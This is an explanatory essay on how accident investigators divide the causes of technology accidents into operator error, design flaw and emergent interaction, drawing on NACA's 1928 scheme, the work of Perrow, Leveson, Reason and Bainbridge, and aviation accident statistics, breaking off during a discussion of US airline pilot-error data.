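# Operator Error, Design Flaw and Emergent Interaction: How the Causes of Technology Accidents Divide

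## What counts as operator error, design flaw or emergent interaction

After an accident with an aircraft, a chemical plant or a computer system, investigators usually record what caused it, and agencies then count the causes across many accidents. Since at least the 1920s, those counts have rested on a rough division between mistakes by the people running a machine and faults in the machine itself. Later theorists added a third category, accidents in which every part does what its makers intended but the combination causes harm. The counts matter because they influence how regulators try to prevent accidents. A regulator who believes that pilots cause most crashes will spend on training, or on automation that takes over from the pilot, while one who believes that bad design causes most of them will change the rules for designers.

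Machines now do much of the work that operators used to do. Autopilots, driverless cars and AI agents (AI systems that use tools or machinery to pursue a goal a person has given them) differ in their autonomy, meaning how much they do between points of human involvement. As autonomy grows, operator error seems likely to cause fewer accidents, with other causes taking its place. Whether accident records can confirm this depends on what the cause labels mean and who applies them.

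### The three categories, and deliberate misuse

Operator error is a mistake or omission by a person running or supervising the system at the time of the accident, such as a cook forgetting a pan of oil on the hob. A design flaw is a fault in specification, engineering, code, training or interface that was present before anyone used the system. For example, hob knobs may be in a different order from the burners, so that cooks keep lighting the wrong one. Emergent interaction is harm that comes from how parts, people or systems combined, and it can happen without any single part failing. Suppose a cook with a pan on the hob has a window open to let out steam and steps outside to take in a parcel. A draught shuts the front door, which latches whenever it closes, and the pan burns with nobody able to reach it. The latch worked, and neither opening the window nor taking in the parcel was a mistake.

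These categories overlap. When a cook turns the wrong knob on a stove with a confusing layout, one analyst will classify the accident as operator error and another as a design flaw. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, thinks that many accidents blamed on operators should be attributed to the design of the system and its interface.

Theorists also disagree about whether components must fail for an accident to count as an interaction. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, has in mind two or more failures, perhaps small, that combine in a way no designer anticipated. In his household example, as Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells it, a morning begins with a cracked coffee pot and ends with a missed interview, because the car keys are behind a locked door, the neighbour's car will not start and the bus drivers are on strike. Leveson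 does not require any failure. In the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander, she writes, the components met their requirements, and the problem was their effect on the whole system. The definition above covers both versions.

However, Leveson calls those two losses errors in system design, and almost any interaction accident could be described the same way, since somebody might have foreseen the combination. One workable way to separate the categories is to look at the repair. The cause is a design flaw if one part was wrong and correcting it would have prevented the accident, and an interaction if each part would pass inspection alone and the repair is to change how they connect. This fits Peter Ladkin's reason for classifying aviation accidents, which is that classes are useful when they call for different methods of prevention.

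Ladkin adds that the classification depends on what the analyst treats as one part. He discusses two Boeing 737 crashes in the 1990s. Investigators concluded that in both, the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. A jam in one hydraulic valve had let another travel too far. An analyst who treats the rudder's control unit as a single part will record a component failure, while one who considers the two valves inside it separately has some grounds for recording an interaction, because one valve disturbed the other.

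Deliberate misuse is harm that someone intended to cause with the system. It fits none of the three categories, because they cover only outcomes that nobody wanted. The accident definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil flying, likewise excludes injuries that are "self-inflicted or inflicted by other persons", as quoted in Holloway and Johnson's *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*. Deliberate misuse also needs different remedies because, unlike a mechanical fault, a person who intends harm can adapt to a safeguard. An arsonist can use a perfectly designed hob without making a mistake, and if the hob becomes harder to misuse, he may find something else to light.

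When someone breaks a rule to take a short cut and this leads to an accident, it counts as operator error. It is not misuse in this sense, because the person has no wish to harm anyone. *The Human Contribution* compares such routine violations to the muddy tracks that people wear across a park because the planned paths take too long.

### The 1928 form and its seaplane

In early 1928 the US War, Navy and Commerce departments classified aircraft crashes by different definitions, so nobody could compare their totals. The officials responsible for aeronautics in the three departments turned to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aeronautical research body, whose special committee met sixteen times between March and July. NACA's *Aircraft Accidents* (1928) set out the resulting method of analysis, which was built around a single chart.

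The chart listed immediate causes down the side: personnel, materiel, miscellaneous (weather, darkness or terrain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen) and undetermined. It listed underlying causes, such as a pilot's inexperience or a faulty inspection, across the top. "Personnel" meant only the people operating the aircraft, in the air or on the ground. Disobeying orders, for instance by performing low aerobatics against regulations, counted as pilot error. "Materiel" covered anything that broke or handled badly, whether the cause was materials, design, maintenance or inspection.

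These headings do not match the three categories exactly. A mechanic's mistake a week before the accident goes under materiel, though it is neither a fault from before the aircraft entered use nor an error by someone operating it at the time. No heading covers emergent interaction. Where two factors combined, the analyst assigned each a percentage of the accident.

The committee called its main division, between personnel and materiel, "more or less arbitrary", since every defect in an aircraft can be traced to somebody's error in operation, inspection, maintenance, manufacture or design. It drew the line at the operating crew to call attention to defects in the machine, including those that people had caused.

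In its worked example, the engine of John Doe's seaplane stops at 200 feet, above a headland with a bay on one side and open sea on the other. Doe, an experienced pilot who has flown 30 hours in the preceding month, can land into the wind on the sea or across the wind in the bay. He starts toward the sea, changes his mind at 100 feet and turns for the bay with the nose held up. The seaplane stalls and spins into the land. The crash destroys the aircraft, seriously injures Doe and kills his passenger. Inside the engine, a tooth of the magneto timing gear, part of the ignition system, has broken at a visible hardening crack and stripped the other teeth.

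The committee attributed 25% of this accident to materiel and 75% to personnel, because Doe had two chances to land safely and took neither. It divided the personnel share into 35 points for error of judgment (the wavering) and 40 for poor technique (pulling the nose up when he should have sensed the stall coming). It assigned all 25 materiel points to the ignition system, with manufacturing inspection as the underlying cause.

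These numbers are not calculated, and the committee offered the pilot's split only as the closest approximation it could reach. Critics soon objected that different analysts would assign different weights, and NACA responded with a small test on its own members. Investigators have since largely given up percentages, though courts still use them to divide liability. Holloway and Johnson attribute the investigators' change to a recognition that there may be no objective way to rank a human error against a failure of management or engineering.

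### Where the inquiry stops

The category of the seaplane crash depends on how far back an investigator traces its causes. An investigator who stops at the last person who could have prevented the crash stops at Doe and classes the whole accident as operator error. One who asks why the engine quit finds that a factory inspector passed a gear with a visible crack. Had the inspector rejected the gear, the engine would not have quit and Doe would not have bungled the landing. That fault was present before anyone flew the aircraft, so it is closest to a design flaw.

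Manufacturers also contributed to the accident. One hardened the gear badly, and another built an airframe that would spin when a pilot held its nose too high. NACA itself observed that statistics on causes merely charge most tail spins to pilots, while designs less prone to spin, or better training, would do much to prevent the deaths. By that reasoning, many of Doe's 40 points for technique could be reassigned to the aircraft's designer. The accident could even be classed as an emergent interaction, since it took both the stopped engine and Doe's change of mind to bring the seaplane down. He could have survived the stopped engine by landing straight ahead, and with a running engine he could have changed his mind with little risk.

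Jens Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop looking. Leveson argues that investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they find someone suitable. She reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the reports had stopped there, usually with the operators. Perrow also finds that operators are generally blamed first. He suggests that blaming them is attractive because, if they were at fault, the system needs only new or better-trained operators and can otherwise stay as it is.

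Holloway and Johnson found contrary evidence in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, which analysed major investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, covering air, sea, rail, road, pipelines and hazardous materials. They concluded that the results refute the charge that investigators look for someone to blame at the expense of organisational causes. Both findings may be right about their own samples, since Leveson studied software-related aerospace losses and Holloway and Johnson studied one well-resourced agency's largest inquiries. If so, the depth of an investigation varies with who investigates and what they investigate, and the apparent share of operator error will vary with that depth.

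### One primary cause or many contributing factors

A second choice comes when someone enters the finished investigation into a database. Some databases record one primary cause per accident, as judged by the investigator or coder. Others list every contributing factor. ICAO defines a contributing factor as any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe (reproduced in IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations*, 2023).

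Percentages for primary causes add up to 100%, but those for contributing factors can add up to much more, because one accident may have several. If a hundred crashes were exactly like Doe's, a coder who had to choose one cause and followed NACA's weights would report operator error in all of them and design flaws in none. A coder who listed contributing factors would report both operator error and a fault in the machine in all of them. Both coders would be correct, but one database's "caused by" figure can't be meaningfully compared with the other's "involved" figure.

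A real case has more strands. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to fly the approach named after the Rozo radio beacon, and a pilot typed "R" into the flight management computer. The computer took "R" to mean a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between the request and the wrong entry, each sufficient by itself in formal logic:

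- The captain entered the waypoint without the normal check by the other pilot.
- The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path.
- The chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the closest.
- The airline had not properly trained crews about duplicate identifiers.
- The supplier of the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how the two differed.
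- No single world standard governed such databases.

The two lapses in the cockpit are operator errors, and the missing warning and the poor training are design flaws. The chart and the computer each made sense alone, so the mismatch between them looks most like an emergent interaction. The last two items help to explain why nobody had caught it. If a database allowed only one primary cause, Cali's classification would depend on the coder's preference.

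IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wants official accident reports to replace the word "cause" with "contributing factors", because "cause" tends to oversimplify. Pilots have an obvious interest in this change, since single-cause reports name them most often, but the Cali accident still supports their argument. The drawback is that a long list of factors doesn't show which mattered most, and someone with a limited safety budget needs to know that.

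### Share and rate

Even if every accident is classified correctly, the percentages can mislead. A share is the percentage of recorded accidents in a category, while a rate is the number of accidents per unit of use, such as per million flights or miles. The invented figures below describe a system before and after automation takes over most of the operator's work.

| Cause | Before, per million operations | Share before | After, per million operations | Share after |
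|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | 70 | 70% | 14 | 29% |
| Design flaw | 25 | 25% | 25 | 51% |
| Emergent interaction | 5 | 5% | 10 | 20% |
| All accidents | 100 | 100% | 49 | 100% |

A category's share is its own rate divided by the total rate. For design flaws that is 25/100 before automation and 25/49 after it, so their share doubles from 25% to 51% even though the design is exactly as dangerous as before. The share rises because the system now has about half as many accidents in total. Emergent interactions did become more frequent, but their rate doubled while their share quadrupled. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that automation had made the design much worse.

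Shares alone don't determine rates. The share of design accidents would also rise from 25% to 51% if the total stayed at 100 per million operations and design accidents rose from 25 to 51 per million. Raw counts mislead when the number of operations changes. If operations grow from one million to two million a year, design accidents rise from 25 to 50 with no change in risk per operation. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that safety should be compared by accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

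Shares can still help set priorities. In the invented system, design flaws now account for half of the remaining accidents, which is a good reason to work on design next. That share isn't evidence that design has got worse.

### What a database needs before it can show a shift

The definitions have to stay the same, or someone has to recode the old cases. According to the *Sixteenth Annual Report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1930), experience with the chart soon showed that a number of definitions needed clarifying, and NACA issued a revision that year. In 1936 it altered and added to the immediate causes because some accidents did not fit. Definitions were still changing decades later. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* records that a 2008 meeting agreed to amend the definition of "causes" while the definition of "contributing factors" was still to come.

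The database also needs a measure of use that suits the activity, such as landings for landing accidents or miles for road crashes. The first results from NACA's method covered 1,432 military and 1,400 civil accidents, and analysts attributed slightly less than half of them to pilots. That share doesn't show whether pilots were erring more or less often than in earlier years, because it doesn't account for the number of flights.

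Equal depth of investigation is harder to maintain over time. Holloway and Johnson note that the 1928 form stopped at "poor technique", while a modern report may spend many pages on what the pilot perceived and how the pilot reasoned, and psychologists now work on the investigating teams. In the invented system before automation, 70 of every 100 accidents were attributed to operator error. If better-trained investigators re-examined those 70, found that a misleading display had caused the operator's mistake in 20 of them, and recoded those 20 as design flaws, the design share would rise from 25% to 45%, though neither the machines nor the accidents had changed.

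Automation may make this worse, because automated machines often log more of what they do. Evidence about the machine can then improve while the operator's role shrinks, and both changes reduce the share of accidents recorded as operator error. A later analyst cannot separate the two effects unless each entry notes how far the investigator went and why the inquiry ended there.

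## What theories of accidents predict about the mix of causes

Accident theorists disagree about how much automation would shift the causes of accidents away from operators. Some treat the operator as the weak part of the system, which implies that automating the job would prevent most accidents. Others think that operators' mistakes come mostly from the design and management around them, or that automation causes accidents of its own. Several of these theorists wrote little about autonomy, so their predictions are partly inferred from the mechanisms they describe.

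### Unsafe acts

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company attributed 88% of industrial accidents to unsafe acts by people and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions. He considered the other 2% unpreventable. He pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes, which Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* lists as a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino keeps the later ones from falling, and Heinrich advised removing the cause that was closest to the accident and easiest to prevent.

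*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) traces Heinrich's percentages to a study of about 75,000 cases in the late 1920s. Heinrich took 12,000 at random from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. Manuele, a safety consultant, objects that such files rarely include the cause of an accident. Nobody can check how Heinrich determined the causes, because his research has never been found. The people who prepared a fifth edition of his book had only the earlier editions to work from.

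Heinrich also attributed each accident to either a person or a machine, never both. A Pennsylvania study of 91,773 cases from 1953 allowed both and found hazardous conditions in 92% of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93%. At least 85% of those injuries must therefore have involved both, and under Heinrich's rule, whether each of these was attributed to a person or a machine would have depended on the coder's policy.

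Heinrich may not have minded this, because he argued in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* that the purpose of statistics should determine their form, and his purpose was prevention. His eighth axiom gives management the responsibility for preventing accidents. One of his defenders told *Safety+Health* that the numbers were never meant as statistical data. If that is right, the 88% can't be used as a baseline for measuring a later shift in the mix of causes.

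Manuele prefers a rule from the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of an operation's problems come from the system and 15% from the worker. Manuele says he reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 1,700 incident reports, but he also says about 80% of them had inadequate information on causes. Deming's figure seems to have no better support than the one it reverses.

Taken literally, Heinrich's split implies that if automation removed every unsafe act and changed nothing else, 12 of every 100 accidents would remain. Unsafe conditions would cause ten of those, so their share would rise from 10% to 83% even though they caused no more accidents than before. Under the theory, each accident follows a single chain of causes, so emergent interaction is not a possible cause.

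### Failures that combine

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core melted. He argued that two properties of a system determine how vulnerable it is to such accidents.

The first is interactive complexity. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, for example because they sit close together or share a supply. In a linear system, effects pass along an expected sequence. One example in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from his book, is a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where the oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where it warmed up and flowed faster. It then leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and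 exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

The second property is tight coupling, meaning processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack. A failure then spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failures are easy to understand even when nobody can stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

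Perrow separates component-failure accidents from system accidents. In a component-failure accident, a component fails and the consequences follow a foreseeable path. The "component" may be a design, equipment, a procedure, an operator, a supply or the environment, so this class includes most operator errors and most design flaws. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. Three Mile Island had four failures, and Perrow thinks the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

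Perrow called system accidents, or "normal accidents", "uncommon, even rare" (*Normal Accidents*, 1999, p. 5). He used "normal" to describe a property of the system, not how often it has accidents. He later wrote that component-failure accidents are vastly more frequent. He excluded the Challenger shuttle accident, the Bhopal chemical leak and Chernobyl from his category because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he also excluded the Fukushima meltdown because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

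Perrow's theory implies that interactions will cause accidents more often where automation adds hidden connections and removes slack, but not that they will become the main cause of accidents in automated systems. Automation doesn't have to have these effects, and Perrow notes that engineers often make systems more linear over time. The jet engine, for instance, is less complex in his sense than the piston engine.

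Safety devices can also add connections. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Whether good organisations can prevent them

Researchers mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some hazardous organisations have very few accidents despite complexity and tight coupling. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. They credited the good records to agreement on safety goals, constant learning from near misses, heavy redundancy, and a culture that combined central command with local initiative. Perrow doubts that an organisation can combine the two, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, while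 unexpected interactions require judgement by the people nearest to them.

Dulac and colleagues think the Berkeley examples don't test Perrow's claim. Air traffic controllers deliberately keep coupling loose by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. So the good records may show that decoupling works, which Perrow would accept.

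Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also simplify a system, decouple its parts or replace a hazardous material. They can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

Another objection is that Perrow's theory is too vague. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that it applies to very few accidents and that its ill-defined concepts leave doubt about which ones. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes the related criticism that the theory has no criteria for quantifying complexity. This makes the theory hard to test, because an analyst who cannot measure complexity beforehand can always call a system complex after it has had a system accident. Hopkins,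 in *Issues in safety science*, concludes that the theory fails to explain any real accident. His explicit complaint about testing, however, is about the Berkeley school, because he finds it impossible to identify real high-reliability organisations on which to test its ideas.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defends Perrow by arguing that a small category can still be important and that doubts about particular cases don't undermine the concept. He may be right about the concept, but his defense doesn't help someone who has to classify the accidents in a database.

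Downer also describes a kind of accident that Perrow overlooked, the epistemic accident, which is caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. The skin had straps to contain any tear, and engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspections to find them before they reached a dangerous 40 inches. Laboratory tests and decades of experience supported this belief, but tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined up.

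The fault existed before the aircraft entered service, so it counts as a design flaw even if no designer was careless. Downer expects such accidents to be more likely in highly innovative systems, and he thinks engineers learn from them. If he is right, design flaws should be most frequent when an autonomous technology is new and decline as it matures.

### What lies behind an operator's mistake

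The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by people in direct contact with the system, from latent conditions. In a passage that Manuele quotes, Reason's examples of the latter include poor design, gaps in supervision, maintenance failures and "clumsy automation". Latent conditions can go unnoticed for years until they combine with an active failure and local circumstances to breach the system's defences. In the "Swiss cheese" version of the model, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

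Manuele gives a case that fits this model well. A plant produces a toxic gas with no smell or colour, and its old detection system keeps deteriorating. An auditor recommends replacing the system, but managers decline and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. A procedure requires workers to test the air before they enter the area, but supervisors let them skip the test. When the detector and the alarm both fail, a worker enters without testing the air and dies.

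A coder who records only the last human act will call this accident operator error. In Reason's terms, the worker's act was an active failure, and the latent conditions included the worn-out detector, the staff cut and the lax supervision. None of the three is clearly a design flaw, because they arose while the plant was running. Bad management doesn't fit neatly into a classification that includes only operators, designs and interactions.

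In Reason's model, automation can remove operators' active failures while leaving many latent conditions in place. The share of accidents attributed to operator error should then fall sharply in a database of primary causes, but less in a database of contributing factors, which would already have included the latent conditions behind the older accidents.

Rasmussen doubted whether "human error" is a useful category, partly because investigators must choose where to stop tracing causes. He also argued, in a point Leveson takes up, that people rarely follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear plants, and that given their workload they are usually sensible not to. Workers can put pressure on managers without striking by "working to rule", or following every instruction to the letter, and the result can be chaos. An "error" may therefore mean a departure from either the written procedure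 or the way competent people actually do the job.

Investigators who judge people's actions against the written procedure can often find an error by somebody. This suggests that the share of accidents attributed to operator error depends partly on how many operators there are to examine. That share would fall as automation removed operators, even if the reasons for accidents stayed much the same. Investigators might also start finding errors by the people who remained, such as a remote supervisor or a programmer.

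### Accidents in which nothing failed

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says that the domino and Swiss cheese models both describe accidents as linear chains of events. Leveson (2004) accepts that such models work well for relatively simple systems and for losses that start with the failure of a physical part, but she thinks newer systems are reaching the limits of what these models can explain.

Her alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and acts on a model of the process's state. Managers and regulators exercise control at higher levels. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, feedback is missing, the controller's model is wrong, or two controllers give conflicting commands.

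The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its sensors registered a jolt as the landing legs unfolded, and its software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The components met their requirements.

Leveson told the trade magazine Control that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". She blamed growing complexity and tighter coupling, which computers and software make worse. This is a more direct prediction than Perrow's, and it covers more accidents. But individual cases such as the Mars Polar Lander can't show that such accidents are becoming more common. To show that, someone would have to count accidents without failures, per unit of use, over a period in which software spread.

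Even then, coders might not record them as interactions. A coder could easily call a missing requirement in the lander's software a design flaw, much as Leveson herself did. If her theory is right, design flaws and emergent interactions should rise together, and the boundary between them should depend on the coder.

### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. One irony is that the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge doesn't claim that designers' errors replace operators' errors, though later summaries sometimes say she does. She adds that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some errors are reported more readily than others and people may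 disagree about where an error came from.

The other irony is that the designer still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be rare and hard, such as taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect people to do them badly:

- Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while one who is out of practice may overshoot and set it swinging.
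- Operators need to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over in an emergency has no such time.
- Even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
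- An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

These problems may also appear late. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A study of the first few years of automation could therefore find few takeover errors and underestimate how many would come later.

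Her argument is compatible with an overall fall in operator error. Suppose that operators deal with 1,000 disturbances a year and mishandle 1% of them, causing ten accidents. Automation then handles 950 of the disturbances and leaves the 50 hardest. If operators mishandle 10% of those, they cause five accidents. Accidents from operator error have halved, but a person who steps in is ten times as likely to fail. An accident database would show the fall in accidents, but calculating the failure rate would also require a count of how often people took over. Even that count wouldn't show whether people failed more often because they had lost skill or because the cases were harder.

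Bainbridge's remedies include practice on simulators and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She suggests that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training. More than forty years later, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) presents her argument as a warning about unskilled supervisors. It lists the operator's growing importance first among the ironies, whereas her own list starts with the designer's errors.

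### The predictions compared

Most of these theories are consistent with a falling share of operator error, so finding such a fall in a database is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. They differ more in the rates they predict. The predictions below are for rising autonomy. Those for Bainbridge and Leveson are close to what they wrote, while the others extend a theory to a question its author mostly left open.

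| Theory | Operator error | Design flaw | Emergent interaction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | Nearly disappears as people leave the work | Same rate, much larger share | No place in the theory | Total accidents barely fall when machines replace operators |
| Perrow | Remains common, as a component failure | Remains common, as a component failure | Rare, but more frequent where automation adds complexity and tightens coupling | Complex, tightly coupled systems have no more system accidents than simple ones |
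| High-reliability research | Low in well-run organisations | Falls as organisations learn | Good organisation can keep it very low | Well-run organisations with complex, tightly coupled systems still have many accidents |
| Downer | No specific prediction | High in new technologies, then declines | As for Perrow | New designs produce no more surprises than mature ones |
| Reason | Falls sharply as a primary cause, less as a contributing factor | Persists, and more often becomes the primary cause | Major accidents still combine several conditions | Contributing factors shift as much as primary causes do |
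| Rasmussen | Share falls as there are fewer operators to examine | Share depends on how far back investigators look | Share depends on how far back investigators look | Investigators with different stopping points find the same shares |
| Leveson | Often a symptom of poor control | Rises with software | Rises with software, often without any failure | Accidents without failures stay equally rare per unit of use as software spreads |
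| Bainbridge | May fall overall, but takeovers go wrong more often | Can be a major source of problems | No specific prediction | Operators who rarely take over do it as well as those in constant practice |

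## Aviation: a century of recorded causes

Aviation has an unusually long record of coded accident causes, covering a century in which machines took over much of pilots' work. According to a popular summary of that record, machines caused most accidents in the early days of flying, and people cause most of them now. If that is right, the share of operator error rose while automation spread, the opposite of what most accident theories would predict.

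### Were early accidents mostly mechanical?

The claim that pilots cause a growing share of accidents often appears as a chart of percentages. Albright (2015), in *Accident Rates*, reproduces one from a handbook on crew resource management, which trains pilots to work as a team. Albright accepts that the share has risen, but points out that the number of accidents caused by pilots has fallen, even with many more flights. Both can be true if other kinds of accident fell faster.

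The claim may also come partly from how the industry tells its own history. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* describes an early period of technical improvement, then a shift to human factors in the 1970s and to organisations in the 1990s. Those dates show when safety specialists took up each subject, but a reader could easily mistake them for when the causes of accidents changed.

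According to a much-repeated statistic from the First World War, known as "90-8-2", 90% of British airmen's deaths were due to their own deficiencies, 8% to their aircraft and 2% to the enemy. But this is a poor baseline. Birkhoff and Ludwig's *Death in the sky* quotes a later count of 153 British military pilots who died while flying in the first 17 months of the war. Enemy action killed 58% of them, and 42% died in training or operational mishaps. Neither set of figures shows that mechanical failure was the main cause of early deaths.

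The Royal Air Force kept better numbers. In Hansard (1925), the record of the British Parliament, the air minister attributed 142 accidents over 14 months to pilots' errors of judgment, 25 to failures of the engine or its installation, and 23 to both together. Two weeks later, in Hansard (1925), another minister attributed two of the year's 44 fatal accidents to defects in engines and none to defects in machines. The ministry was responsible for the aircraft, so it had some reason to prefer pilot error as an explanation. In Hansard (1926), the air minister was more cautious and told Parliament that many accidents resulted from a combination of causes.

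In its first American results, NACA attributed slightly less than half of accidents to pilots. The aircraft could therefore account for a larger share, but the remainder also included accidents attributed to weather, darkness and terrain.

Humphreys, Edgerton and DeVore (1938), in *Preliminary Analysis of Accidents in Scheduled Air Commerce*, reviewed 112 US airline accidents between January 1934 and February 1938 for the Bureau of Air Commerce, then the federal regulator. They attributed 64 (57%) to pilots, 35 (31%) to the aircraft, five to maintenance crews and eight to other causes. Among the 28 fatal accidents, they counted at least three aircraft failures: a broken propeller, a badly designed aileron and a structure that let the tail flutter until parts came off.

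So the aircraft itself was a bigger problem then than it later became, but it was not the main cause of accidents in this record. Engines were its weakest part. Engine and propeller failures directly caused 21 of the accidents and contributed to 18 more. If the aircraft was ever the main cause, as is popularly claimed, that must have been before anyone coded causes systematically.

Humphreys and colleagues also distinguished direct causes from contributing ones. They attributed no accidents to dispatchers, the airline staff who clear flights to leave, because a dispatcher never had the final authority to make a pilot go. Yet they thought dispatchers' poor judgment had contributed to at least 20 accidents, which a table of direct causes would not show.

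They ranked emotional instability first among the causes of the pilots' mistakes, but they also concluded that aircraft had become complicated faster than crews could adjust. An airline pilot with more than 12,000 hours of experience had listed 87 duties that pilots had besides handling the aircraft, such as calculating fuel consumption, logging carburettor temperatures and checking post office forms. Automatic pilots made flying easier but did not "take over" as some people assumed. By this account, design flaws contributed to some of the 64 pilot errors.

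They also noticed that accidents were most common among the newest aircraft, and they suggested longer testing before an aircraft entered airline service. The pattern fits Downer's expectation that new technology brings surprises. However, they didn't count how many aircraft of each age were flying. Airlines were replacing their fleets quickly, so new aircraft may have had the most accidents because they did much of the flying.

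### Boeing's thirty years of jets

The best-known figures on pilot error come from Boeing. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, Weener (1992), who was Boeing's chief engineer for safety and reliability, covered hull losses among large commercial jets worldwide from 1959 to 1990. A hull loss is an accident that damages an aircraft beyond economic repair. Investigating authorities named the flight crew as the primary cause of 70% to 77% of these losses, and the proportion stayed fairly constant for 30 years.

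Early jets had much higher loss rates than later types, and by the last 15 years of the period the overall rate had settled at about 1.5 losses per million flights. If the crew's share of losses stayed the same while the total rate fell, the rate of losses caused by crews must have fallen about as fast as the rest, so a steady share doesn't mean that pilots failed to improve.

Boeing's figures for US airlines from 1959 to 1991, reproduced in *Study Urges Application of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Methods* (Enders, 1993), show the same stability. The crew was the primary cause of 65 of the 93 losses with known causes from 1959 to 1981 (70%) and 21 of the 29 from 1982 to 1991 (72%). The airplane was the primary cause of 11 losses (12%) in the first period and four (14%) in the second. The figures for 1959 to 1981 were calculated by subtracting Boeing's totals for the last ten years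 from its totals for the whole period.

The later numbers are small enough for a few cases to matter. Another five losses from that decade still had no known cause. If investigators had eventually attributed all five to the airplane, the crew's share would have been 62%, and if they had attributed all five to the crew, it would have been 76%. Neither figure would suggest much of a shift in causes from machine to human, or the reverse.

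Weener warned that these percentages are based on a single primary cause per accident, which leaves out maintenance, air traffic control and weather, even though these often contribute before the crew does anything. The crew is the last link in the chain of events, and authorities usually name it as the primary cause when they judge that it should have prevented the accident.

That is close to NACA's reasoning about the seaplane pilot John Doe, and it means the 70% figure depends partly on how much investigators expect a competent crew to recover from. Enders similarly notes that many causes attributed to crews begin elsewhere, for example with managers or with designs that make the crew's mistake possible.

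A category's share of accidents can depend heavily on whether studies count primary causes or contributing factors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2002), Boeing studies cited maintenance as a primary cause of 3% of hull losses but as a contributing factor in about 10%.

The contents of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) list no chart of primary causes. The company now sorts accidents by what happened, such as a loss of control or a runway excursion (leaving the runway). This avoids arguments about blame, but the categories don't show whether the share of accidents attributed to the crew has changed since the early 1990s.

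### Pilot error in US airline mishaps, 1983–2002

Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, did find a change. They analysed 558 of the 604 US domestic airline accidents that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported over 20 years. They excluded the rest, mostly because information was missing.

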